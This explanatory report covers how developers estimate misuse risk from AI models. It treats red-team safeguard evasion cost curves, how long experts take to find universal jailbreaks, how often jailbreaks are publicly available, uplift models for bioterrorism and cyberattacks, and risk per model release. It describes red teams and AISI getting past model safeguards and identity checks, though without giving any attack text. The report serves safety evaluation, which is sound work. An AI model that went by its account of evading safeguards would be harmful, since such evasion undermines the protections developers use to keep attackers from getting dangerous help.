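The number of tries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because one try might take an afternoon of careful writing and another a fraction of a second. In practice, attackers run out of time, money or accounts.

Suppose an attacker makes ten tries an hour and has 50 hours, enough for the 500 tries in the main example. If the developer closes any account after 20 blocked requests, and setting up a new account takes five hours, the attacker can make only about 150 tries in that time, and the chance of success falls from 39% to 14%. The failure rate per query is still 1 in 1,000, so a developer that reported only that rate would not show the benefit of closing accounts.

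An attacker can pay someone else to find a jailbreak. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. The four people who completed its challenge spent an estimated average of 50 hours each, so the company calculated that the top reward came to $520 an hour. By February 2026 it had raised the maximum to $45,000, or $900 an hour at the same pace. Clymer and colleagues define a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. A novice with nearly $30,000 could have offered more than Anthropic's top reward in 2025, but not its top reward in 2026.

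Clymer and colleagues propose a safeguard evaluation that uses time as its unit. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Each red team member then tries to get the safeguarded model to fulfill as many as possible. The developer plots the number of requests each member has gotten the model to fulfill against the time that member has spent getting past the safeguards. The researchers call the result a "safeguard evasion cost" curve.

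The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. During the main test, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores. It sets the penalty by measuring how long a second red team takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then combines the adjusted curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. The next stage of the method uses the combined curve to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker.

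The curve's shape would show which kind of failure the developer faces. If failures were independent and occurred once in 1,000 tries, a red-teamer making ten tries an hour would get one request fulfilled every 100 hours on average, and the curve would climb slowly and steadily. With a universal jailbreak, the curve would stay near zero for hours or weeks and then rise sharply.

Clymer and colleagues set most of the conditions in the red team's favor. Its members can try the easiest requests first, search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and earn bonuses for success. They also learn how each submitted answer scored. A real attacker has to ask for whatever the project needs next, and may not know when an answer is wrong. These advantages make the safeguards look weaker than they are, and a cautious developer should prefer that to overestimating them.

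The safeguards include daily patches for newly discovered jailbreaks, but a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get the entire set of requests fulfilled before the first patch arrived. In the example, experts judge that a real novice could use only about three answers a day, so the test would exaggerate the damage and understate the value of patching. The proposed remedy is to patch after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

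The method works less well for attacks that need only a few answers, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that safeguards slow attackers down without changing which requests they make or in what order. An attacker might instead skip a question that the model refuses and look up the answer in a library, in which case the safeguards would delay the attacker less than the curve implies.

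### How long experts take

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, though the time needed has risen sharply for some of them. The expert effort needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse grew about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies, probably describing the same comparison, gave times of 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one. He attributed such gains to developers' effort and investment in safeguards, not to more capable models.

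More recent models have not kept up that rate of improvement. In April 2026, AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks that take the model many steps. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. OpenAI updated them after the test, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. According to CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

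By contrast, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers, reported in January 2026, took more than 1,700 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. If each hour were an independent try, the 3/N rule from the previous section would put the average time to find one above 560 hours. But the two results involve different systems, testers and tools. According to CNAS, AISI developed a stronger attack method in February that made jailbreaks easier to find. The six hours presumably exclude the work of developing that method.

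A single test also gives an imprecise estimate. If discoveries occur randomly at a steady rate, one success after six hours is consistent with an average discovery time from under 2 hours to more than 200. A developer would need several independent teams to narrow that range.

Averages can also mislead when they cover only the people who succeeded. In Anthropic's challenge, the four people who finished took a mean of 50 hours, but that figure leaves out the time spent by the other 335 who got past the first question. If those 335 had worked for ten hours each, the total would have been 3,550 hours, or nearly 900 hours per complete jailbreak.

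None of these times measures how long a novice would take. An expert's time is best treated as a rough minimum for a novice working alone, which is why Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are more skilled than the attackers they stand in for. A novice might take ten times as long, or never succeed. A 40-fold increase for experts also does not imply a 40-fold increase for novices, because new safeguards cannot further hinder a novice who had no chance against the old ones.

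Skill at jailbreaking is also separate from knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores the two separately, because a jailbreak may take expertise with language models to carry out and still give the most help to someone who knows little about hacking. A trained chemist might have little chance of getting past a classifier that a skilled jailbreaker could get past easily, but the jailbreaker might not notice that the chemistry was wrong.

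The time an expert needs to find a jailbreak doesn't set a minimum for a novice who copies it. If one expert finds a jailbreak in six hours, everyone who reads it could use it until it stops working.

### How often a jailbreak is available

In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". A jailbreak counted as "highly effective" if it still produced answers detailed and accurate enough to help an attacker, and as "publicly known" if a simple internet search would find it. The prediction was a judgment based on red-teaming and on how quickly the company expected to fix problems, not a measured frequency.

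The share of days on which a jailbreak is available depends on how often new ones appear and how long each lasts. If a new one appeared every 50 days and the developer took 5 days to fix it, one would be available 10% of the time, or 40% if the fix took 20 days.

Anthropic had reason to expect that fixes would be quick. In one experiment, its researchers took prompts from earlier red-teaming, generated variations on the first half, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the prompts in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of the questions in one biology test set, up from 17.9%.

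As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no highly effective jailbreak that had become public in more than six months. It had learned of others privately, through its reward program and outside red-teamers, and these took longer to fix than it had hoped. New public jailbreaks therefore seemed rarer than the company had predicted, but any that appeared might last longer.

Even 1 day in 10 can mean very different things to an attacker. Suppose a project lasts 90 days and each day has an independent 10% chance of being open, meaning that a public universal jailbreak works on that day. The chance of at least one open day is

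1 − 0.9^90 = 99.99%

but the average number of open days is only 90 × 0.1 = 9. An attacker who can ask everything in one session is almost certain to get the chance, while one who needs help every day for three months will go without it 90% of the time.

Anthropic believes that attackers benefit far more from sustained help than from a single session, but says it cannot be confident of this. If an attacker needs 30 answers and can use three a day, as in the example from Clymer and colleagues, they need ten open days. They have a 41% chance of getting at least that many.

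The result also changes if open days are consecutive. A jailbreak that works today will probably work tomorrow, because it keeps working until the developer fixes it. The table compares independent days with a single 36-day stretch each year. In both cases, about 1 in 10 days are open.

| Open days needed in a 90-day project | Independent days | One 36-day stretch a year |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.99% | 34% |
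| At least 10 | 41% | 29% |
| At least 30 | almost zero | 18% |

If the open days fall in a single long stretch, most projects miss it. Those that overlap with it get about 26 open days on average, and many of the attackers running them could ask follow-up questions over several weeks. If attackers need sustained help, a developer should worry more about one slow fix than about many quick ones.

Long gaps in protection do happen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on one group of contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic had said it would treat a period when its classifiers were down and the model answered harmful queries as somewhat worse than one with a universal jailbreak. This gap affected about 50,000 people rather than the general public, so it doesn't contradict the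 forecast for public jailbreaks. But Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the main worry was the likelihood of similar mistakes.

Clustering also affects how reassuring it is that Anthropic reported a clean record in February. If each day had an independent 10% chance of being open, the chance of 180 days without an open one would be about 6 in a billion. If the open days instead came in one 36-day stretch each year, a random 180-day period would have a 41% chance of missing it. The record is therefore strong evidence against frequent short openings but only weak evidence against rare long ones. It also covers only the jailbreaks that Anthropic knew about. The company's investigators had found none in private online spaces either, but Anthropic said it was hard to tell whether none existed or the investigators had failed to get into the right places.

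## Converting attackers into risk per year and expected deaths

An attacker who gets past the safeguards still has to carry out an attack, and most would probably fail. To convert risk per attacker into expected deaths per year, an analyst has to estimate how many people try each year, how often a bypass leads to catastrophe, and how many people would then die. A developer can't measure any of these by testing its own model, so annual figures are much less certain than safeguard failure rates.

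### From 20 attackers to 790 deaths

The conversion is a chain of multiplications:

expected deaths per year = attackers per year × chance of a bypass × added chance of catastrophe per bypass × deaths per catastrophe

The invented service has 20 attackers a year, each with a 39% chance of getting through:

20 × 0.394 × 1/10,000 = 0.00079, or about 0.08% a year

0.00079 × 1,000,000 = about 790 deaths a year

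Without safeguards, every attacker would get through:

20 × 1 × 1/10,000 = 0.002, or 0.2% a year

0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 deaths a year

So safeguards that block 99.9% of prohibited requests cut the annual risk by only 61%. Everything else in the chain stays the same, so the cut is simply the chance that an attacker fails on every try, which is 0.999^500. With the same block rate, it could be almost anything:

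| Tries per attacker | Cut in annual risk | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 2 |
| 10 | 99% | 20 |
| 100 | 90% | 190 |
| 500 | 61% | 790 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 1,900 |

The 0.00079 is the expected number of catastrophes in a year, not the probability of at least one. The two are almost equal here because the service would hardly ever cause two catastrophes in the same year. The difference grows as catastrophes become more common. With 20,000 attackers instead of 20, the expected number would be 0.79 a year, but the probability of at least one would be about 55%, because some years would have two or more.

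Expected deaths are a third quantity, an average over many years with no deaths and a rare year with a million. If better hospitals halved the toll of a catastrophe, expected deaths would fall to 395, but the annual probability would still be 0.08%. If that probability stayed the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe would be 0.8% over ten years and 7.6% over a century.

Multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the factors are unrelated, but a skilled attacker is probably better at every step. Suppose ten of the 20 attackers have a 70% chance of a bypass and a 1.9 in 10,000 chance of turning it into a catastrophe, while the other ten have chances of 8.8% and 0.1 in 10,000. The averages are still 39.4% and 1 in 10,000, but the expected deaths rise from 790 to about 1,340.

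*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, concluded that most current risk models assume independent parameters, with little justification. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at the others. But estimating every relationship could add more guesswork than accuracy, because a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten parameters has 45.

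Correlation between attackers' successes is a smaller problem for the calculation. If all 20 attackers bypassed the safeguards in the same 39% of years and none did in the other years, the expected deaths would still be 790. Sharing jailbreaks matters because it raises each attacker's chance of a bypass.

### An uplift model based on time

The example simply assumes that a bypass adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues offer a way to calculate the added risk from the time that attackers are willing to spend. Their uplift model has these inputs:

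| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt |
| T | Time an attacker invests before giving up, which varies between people |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day with an unguarded assistant |
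| E(r) | Extra time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests |

Red-teamers supply E(r) through the evasion-cost curve described in the previous section. Threat experts estimate the other quantities, using tests of the unguarded model for p_pre and Q.

The risk in any scenario is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success over everyone who tries:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f_T(t) dt

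Here f_T(t) is the probability density of T, which describes how many attackers stop at each point. The uplift from the guarded assistant is the difference between two such risks:

U = R_post − R_none

The remaining piece is p_post, the success curve with safeguards in place. With an unguarded assistant, an attacker gets r answers in r/Q days. With safeguards, reaching the same point takes E(r) days longer:

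p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The safeguards therefore move the whole curve to the right. Attackers are no more patient than before, so more of them give up before they succeed.

A small case with made-up numbers shows how this works. Ten people a year make an attempt, and a success kills 10,000. Each attacker makes three requests a day, and getting past the safeguards adds a third of a day per request. Everything now takes twice as long, so the chance of success after 100 days with safeguards is the same as after 50 days without them. (The 0.2% in the first row is the chance after 25 days with an unguarded assistant.)

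| Time invested | Share of attackers | No AI | AI without safeguards | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 days | 30% | 0.5% | 3% | 1% |
| 200 days | 10% | 2% | 8% | 3% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.41% | 2.3% | 0.72% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 410 | 2,300 | 720 |

The guarded assistant adds 720 − 410 = 310 deaths a year. An unguarded one would add 1,890, so the safeguards prevent 84% of those deaths.

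The result would be much worse if each attacker could find a universal jailbreak in 20 days and then use the assistant freely. Because the delay comes only once, the curve would shift by just 20 days, which would do little to stop people who are prepared to spend months. Linear interpolation between the points in the table gives about 1,580 expected deaths, of which the assistant would account for 1,170.

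The published formula for R_none contains a slip. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unguarded assistant, where the definitions require p_none. The corrected form is

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

The printed version would give an uplift of 720 − 2,300 = −1,580 deaths a year in the small case, which would imply that releasing the assistant saves lives.

The model assumes that the number of attempts is the same every year, that the attempts are independent, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant. It also assumes that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks of work, that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes, and that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

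Fixing the number of attempts leaves out anyone who decides to try because the AI makes success look possible. Assuming that attackers never change their requests can make the uplift negative when safeguards are strong, because getting past them may take so long that the guarded curve drops below the curve for no AI. A real attacker would stop using the assistant at that point, so an analyst should use whichever curve is higher.

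Clymer and colleagues call this "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think it is still more useful than no model, but they advise caution wherever a safety case depends on its details. Pessimistic inputs don't fully solve the problem, since a developer that keeps raising false alarms may burden itself unnecessarily.

### An estimate before mitigations

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Righetti, a researcher at the nonprofit GovAI, put real estimates into a similar chain. The paper covers only "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a group of up to five deliberately starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It compares a baseline with a hypothetical future AI that helps many more people with laboratory work and planning.

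The first four of its six parameters have different values for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, other science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. The table gives the values in that order.

| Parameter | Baseline | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|
| A: number of people | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same |
| L: share able to make a virus | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% |
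| O: share who would not be stopped | 67% / 26% / 26% | Same |
| R: would-be attackers per million capable people per year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 |
| E: share of attacks that become epidemics | 20% | Same |
| D: deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same |

O appears to be the share of people who would not be caught or stopped, although Righetti's table labels it as the share who would be. On this reading, multiplying the first five parameters for each group and adding the results gives an annual probability of 0.16% at baseline and 1.1% with the AI, close to the 0.15% and 1.05% that Righetti reports. If O were the share caught, the probability with the AI would be 2.7%. Righetti also calls O a success rate in the report's survey section.

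Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets show 90% ranges.

| | Annual probability, baseline | Annual probability, with the AI | Expected deaths, baseline | Expected deaths, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
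| All reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Experts only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, which may have moved their estimates towards his. Righetti acknowledges this as a trade-off of giving them more information.

In Righetti's model, the AI increases the number of capable people about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the annual probability only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. The AI also changes who the likely attacker is. On the central values, people with biology doctorates account for about three quarters of the baseline risk, while other science and engineering graduates account for 60% of the risk with the AI.

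The model also includes the people whom Clymer and colleagues leave out. Righetti doubles R for the two less expert groups because more people might try if they knew that an AI would improve their chances. If 10% of science and engineering graduates could make a virus, and nothing else changed, expected deaths would stay below 10,000. If instead one in a million of the capable graduates tried each year, expected deaths would stay below 33,000. The effects multiply, so both changes together would push expected deaths above 100,000.

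Another scenario adds an AI that can identify more dangerous viruses. The annual probability rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumes that each epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

Righetti estimated what would happen "absent further mitigations", to help people decide whether mitigations were worth having, so none of these figures is a residual risk. Quoting the 14,000 deaths as the risk from a guarded AI would be like quoting 2,000 for the invented service instead of 790. A developer also couldn't get the residual risk by multiplying the 14,000 by a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to get 14 deaths a year, because about 2,000 of the deaths are in the baseline, which the developer's safeguards don't affect, and attackers can try more than once.

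### Medians and means

Multiplying Righetti's central figures doesn't give the expected deaths he reports. An annual probability of 1.05% times 2.5 million deaths is about 26,000, nearly twice his figure of 14,000. For the baseline, 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750, but he reports 2,000.

This is not an arithmetic error. Righetti ran 100,000 simulations, each with different values drawn from the ranges for the parameters, and the reported death figures are the medians of the results. A simplified example shows what happens. Suppose the annual probability is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and the toll is equally likely to be 100,000, 1 million or 10 million. There are nine combinations, and they give these results:

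| Calculation | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Median probability × median toll (0.1% × 1 million) | 1,000 |
| Median of the nine results | 1,000 |
| Mean probability × mean toll (0.37% × 3.7 million) | 13,690 |
| Mean of the nine results | 13,690 |
| Median probability × mean toll (0.1% × 3.7 million) | 3,700 |

The last line mixes a median with a mean, so its result matches neither kind of average. Multiplying Righetti's central figures also mixes them. He gives the toll a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million and a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail. Its median is 1 million and its mean is about 2.7 million, so the 2.5 million in his table is close to the mean, while the 1.05% is a median. Using the median toll gives 1.05% × 1 million = 10,500 deaths, which is closer to 14,000. The remaining gap is probably because the simulated probabilities have an even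 longer upper tail than a lognormal curve.

In statistics, "expected" normally refers to the mean. If Righetti's simulated death figures were roughly lognormal, their ranges would imply a mean of about 58,000 deaths a year with the AI and 8,000 without it, around four times the figures he reports. Someone weighing costs against benefits would usually want the mean. But the mean depends heavily on the top of each range, where the estimates are least reliable, so there is a reasonable case for reporting both the mean and his figures.

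The 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000 expresses uncertainty about the long-run average, not about how many people would die in a given year. Even with the hypothetical AI, Righetti's central estimate implies that about 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic.

The experts' median annual probability triples in the AI scenario, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rises by only 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000. Righetti took the median separately for each question, so the two medians may come from different experts, and possibly no expert gave both.

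Best guesses cause similar trouble. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, point out that experts who are asked for a central estimate tend to give the mode, the single most likely value. Combining the modes of several experts and several factors doesn't give the mode, the median or the mean of the total. Murray and colleagues, whose lead author works for the nonprofit SaferAI, instead fitted a curve to each expert's best guess and range, and then drew samples from the curves. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a curve whose mean is

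(lower limit + 4 × best guess + upper limit) / 6

With a best guess of 10 attackers and limits of 1 and 1,000, the mean would be about 174. In the experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on small firms, the mean annual loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results.

### Yearly losses from cyberattacks

The ransomware estimate comes from one of nine cyberattack models that Murray and colleagues built. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to give an expected annual loss in dollars. To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps and estimate the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. This accounts for some of the dependence between steps, which would be missed by multiplying each step's overall chance of success.

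They estimated these factors for three levels of AI: no AI, the best available in late 2025, and a hypothetical system that could solve every task in two standard tests of hacking skill. The best available AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models. None of the four factors consistently explained most of the increase.

Nine human experts provided estimates for the ransomware risk model, and a language model simulated experts for the other eight. When both methods were used on the ransomware model, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated ones, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. In two of the nine risk models, the expected loss fell when attackers gained access to current AI. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. These ranges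 left out extreme values, which lowered the mean whether or not the attacks had become less dangerous.

Murray and colleagues ask readers not to base decisions on the exact figures. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the figures, like Righetti's estimates, are not residual risks. The researchers left out safeguards because they judged that determined attackers could still get around most of them. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker obtains access, which would correspond to the 39% in the invented service.

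### Forecasts with safeguards in place

A forecast can include safeguards if the people who make it are told to assume them. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the median expert gave these answers:

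| Condition | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4% belongs to the scenario that starts at 1.25%. The study's abstract mentions the 1.5% and the 0.4% but not the 1.25%, so readers could mistakenly conclude that safeguards cut the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%. The 0.4% also assumes that DNA companies have to check their customers and orders, so it doesn't show what AI safeguards would achieve alone.

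Even so, the 0.4% is closer to a residual risk than anything in Righetti's model. It includes epidemics that would have happened without AI, so subtracting the 0.3% baseline leaves about 0.1 percentage points of risk added by AI. Without the two measures, the same subtraction gives 0.95 points. Differences between medians are only a rough guide, but the experts clearly thought the measures would remove most of the added risk.

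The condition for the 1.5% forecast was met almost immediately. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, although most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the forecast meant that the annual risk was already 1.5%.

Forecasters in a later survey disagreed, again giving a median answer of 0.3%, with the middle half of answers running from 0.005% to 1%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a slightly broader question, which also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage and explicitly included laboratory accidents. The two surveys had different participants, so individuals may not have changed their minds. But people's predictions of what they would believe after an advance in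 AI may be a poor guide to what forecasters believe once it has happened.

The later survey accompanied a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with access to language models to complete the three main tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median annual risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the annual risk at 0.7% if a future trial showed language models raising the success rate from 5% to 25%. They evidently thought a fivefold rise in the success rate would roughly double the risk. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it can't rule out a larger effect from the much stronger models released since.

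### Asking for the annual risk directly

Participants in both surveys estimated the annual probability directly, without working through a chain, and there is a good argument for this. A chain includes only the factors the analyst thought to put in it. If an attack turns out to be profitable, more people will attempt it, and if losses mount, defenders will spend more on security and governments may intervene. An expert who is asked for the annual risk can take these changes into account, but multiplying fixed numbers leaves them out. A chain can also hide disagreement, because experts may agree about every step and still disagree about the total if they doubt that the steps combine as the analyst supposes.

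The usual argument for breaking a risk estimate into parts is that people find narrow questions easier to answer. Two experts asked for the total risk may picture different attackers and targets, so their answers may differ even if they agree on the facts. Some older research on expert judgment found that breaking a question into parts improved estimates, but it did not study AI misuse.

A chain also shows where the risk comes from. If the hypothetical service closed accounts quickly enough to cut each attacker's tries from 500 to 150, its expected deaths would fall from 790 to about 280. A developer could not work that out from an expert's estimate of a 0.08% annual risk. Researchers can also sometimes test a single step, as in the laboratory trial, even though they cannot run an experiment on the annual risk of a catastrophe.

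Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, because the detail could give a false sense of accuracy. They also noted that a model of a few chosen scenarios omits the rest, so its total may be only a lower bound. Omitting scenarios is less of a problem when comparing two safeguards than when trying to show that a system is safe.

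Jackson and colleagues favor using several models and comparing the results. If the totals differ, the comparison can show which assumptions are responsible, and the same safeguard may still help most in every model. Righetti combined the two approaches within one survey. The reviewers estimated each parameter, saw the result the model calculated from their estimates, and then gave an overall judgment that could differ from it. Several reviewers did give a different judgment, but on the whole the judgments stayed close to the model's results.

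Righetti's chain gives an annual probability of about 1% with the hypothetical AI, and the experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed gave 1.25% to 1.5% when asked directly. The two figures cover different events, since Righetti counted only lone-wolf attacks but set a lower threshold for deaths. Their agreement would be reassuring only if the methods were independent, but Righetti co-wrote the survey and used its results to help set several of his parameters.

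## Stating risk per model release

Developers usually judge whether a model is safe enough when they are about to launch it, so they need a risk figure for a single release. To get one, an analyst adds up the yearly rate over the exposure period, the time during which attackers can use the released model. If the rate is steady, this is a single multiplication:

risk per release = yearly rate × exposure period in years

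The invented service has a yearly rate of 0.00079, and its developer replaces each release after six months:

0.00079 × 0.5 = 0.00039, or about 0.04%

If the rate changes, the analyst adds up the risk from each period. Suppose a release carried risk at a rate of 0.16% a year in its first month, while the developer was still fixing newly found jailbreaks, and 0.06% a year for the next five months. The total would be 0.16% × 1/12 + 0.06% × 5/12, which is again about 0.04%.

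Replacing models twice as often halves the figure per release but leaves the yearly risk where it was:

| Time between releases | Releases a year | Risk per release | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 6 months | 2 | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| 3 months | 4 | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 6 to 7 weeks | 8 | 0.01% | 0.08% |

A developer that promised to keep the risk from each release below 1 in 10,000 could therefore meet that limit by releasing eight models a year, without making any of them safer.

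The last column stays constant only if risk builds up with time. Some risk may come from the launch itself, for example if someone misconfigures a filter. If every launch added a one-off risk of 0.01%, moving from six-month to three-month releases would lower the risk per release from 0.05% to 0.03% but raise the yearly risk from 0.10% to 0.12%. Releasing more often could instead reduce the yearly risk if each new version broke the jailbreaks that worked on the last one.

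An attacker who gets help in a release's final week may need months to use it. A per-release risk figure should therefore include catastrophes that happen after the developer withdraws the model, if the model's help led to them.

### When exposure ends

The example assumes that the developer withdraws the old model on the day it launches the new one. Real developers tend to keep both in service. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company launched Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and its successor, Opus 4.6, 73 days later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a list of retirement dates, shows Opus 4.5 in service until January 22, 2027, 424 days after its launch. At the invented service's yearly rate, the risk would be 0.016% for an exposure period of 73 days and 0.09% for one of 424 days.

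Exposure can also end at different times in different places. GitHub (2026) scheduled Opus 4.5's removal from its coding assistant, Copilot, for September 1, 2026, almost five months before the model's retirement from Anthropic's own API. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some of the Claude models they host. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). Exposure can also stop and restart, as it did when Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 three days after launch and restored it 19 days later.

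In early December 2026, Anthropic's list had 18 models still in service. Assigning each one the invented service's yearly risk of 0.08% would give a total of 1.4%, but that would be right only if every model attracted its own 20 attackers. If the same 20 people divided their 500 tries among all 18 models, each equally well guarded, the total would still be 0.08%.

### Releases with no end date

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the model. OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, did it with Kimi K3, which ranked fourth on a widely used index of model ability in July 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A developer can't recall the copies, fix their weaknesses or ban the people who use them. Because the exposure period never ends, a risk figure for such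 a release is meaningful only if the period it covers is stated.

People who run a model themselves can also remove its safeguards. For the invented service, the relevant yearly rate would then be the 0.2% that applies without them:

| Horizon | Risk if the rate stays at 0.2% | Risk if the rate halves each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 0.39% |
| 10 years | 2.0% | 0.40% |
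| 50 years | 9.5% | 0.40% |

If the rate halves each year, any horizon beyond five years gives almost the same figure. The rate might fall because defenses improved, or because attackers moved to newer models, which would lower the old release's figure without making anyone safer. It could also rise for a while as people adapted the model or built better tools around it. Nobody has a long enough record to say which is more likely.

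A model that the developer meant to keep on its own servers can end up in the same position. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic considered whether a thief might copy a model's weights for private use or make an unguarded version widely available. The company thought both unlikely, but its security program does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state-backed attackers. A retired model may also come back into use, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

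### Thirty releases a year

Suppose that every developer kept the risk of each release to 1 in 10,000, and that the industry made 30 releases a year. If each release adds separate risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9999^30 = 0.3% in one year

1 − 0.9999^300 = 3% in ten years

To keep the whole industry to 1 in 10,000 a year, developers would have to keep each release to about 1 in 300,000.

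Thirty is probably too low for 2026. The table shows new versions from two companies. It draws on their release notes, on Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reposts OpenAI's announcements, and on Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | Opus 4.6 (Feb. 5), Sonnet 4.6 (Feb. 17) | GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb. 5), GPT-5.3 Instant (March 3), GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 5), GPT-5.4 mini (March 18) |
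| April to June | Mythos Preview (April), Opus 4.7 (April 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 9), Sonnet 5 (June 30) | GPT-5.5 (by May 28) |
| July to September | Opus 5 (July 24), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Sept. 1), Opus 5.5 (Sept. 22), Sonnet 5.5 (Sept. 28) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 9), GPT-6 Astra (Sept. 3) |
| October and November | Haiku 5.5 (Oct. 7), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (about Nov. 9) | GPT-6.1 Terra (Oct. 26), GPT-6 Rosalind Research (Oct. 30), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (Nov. 17) |

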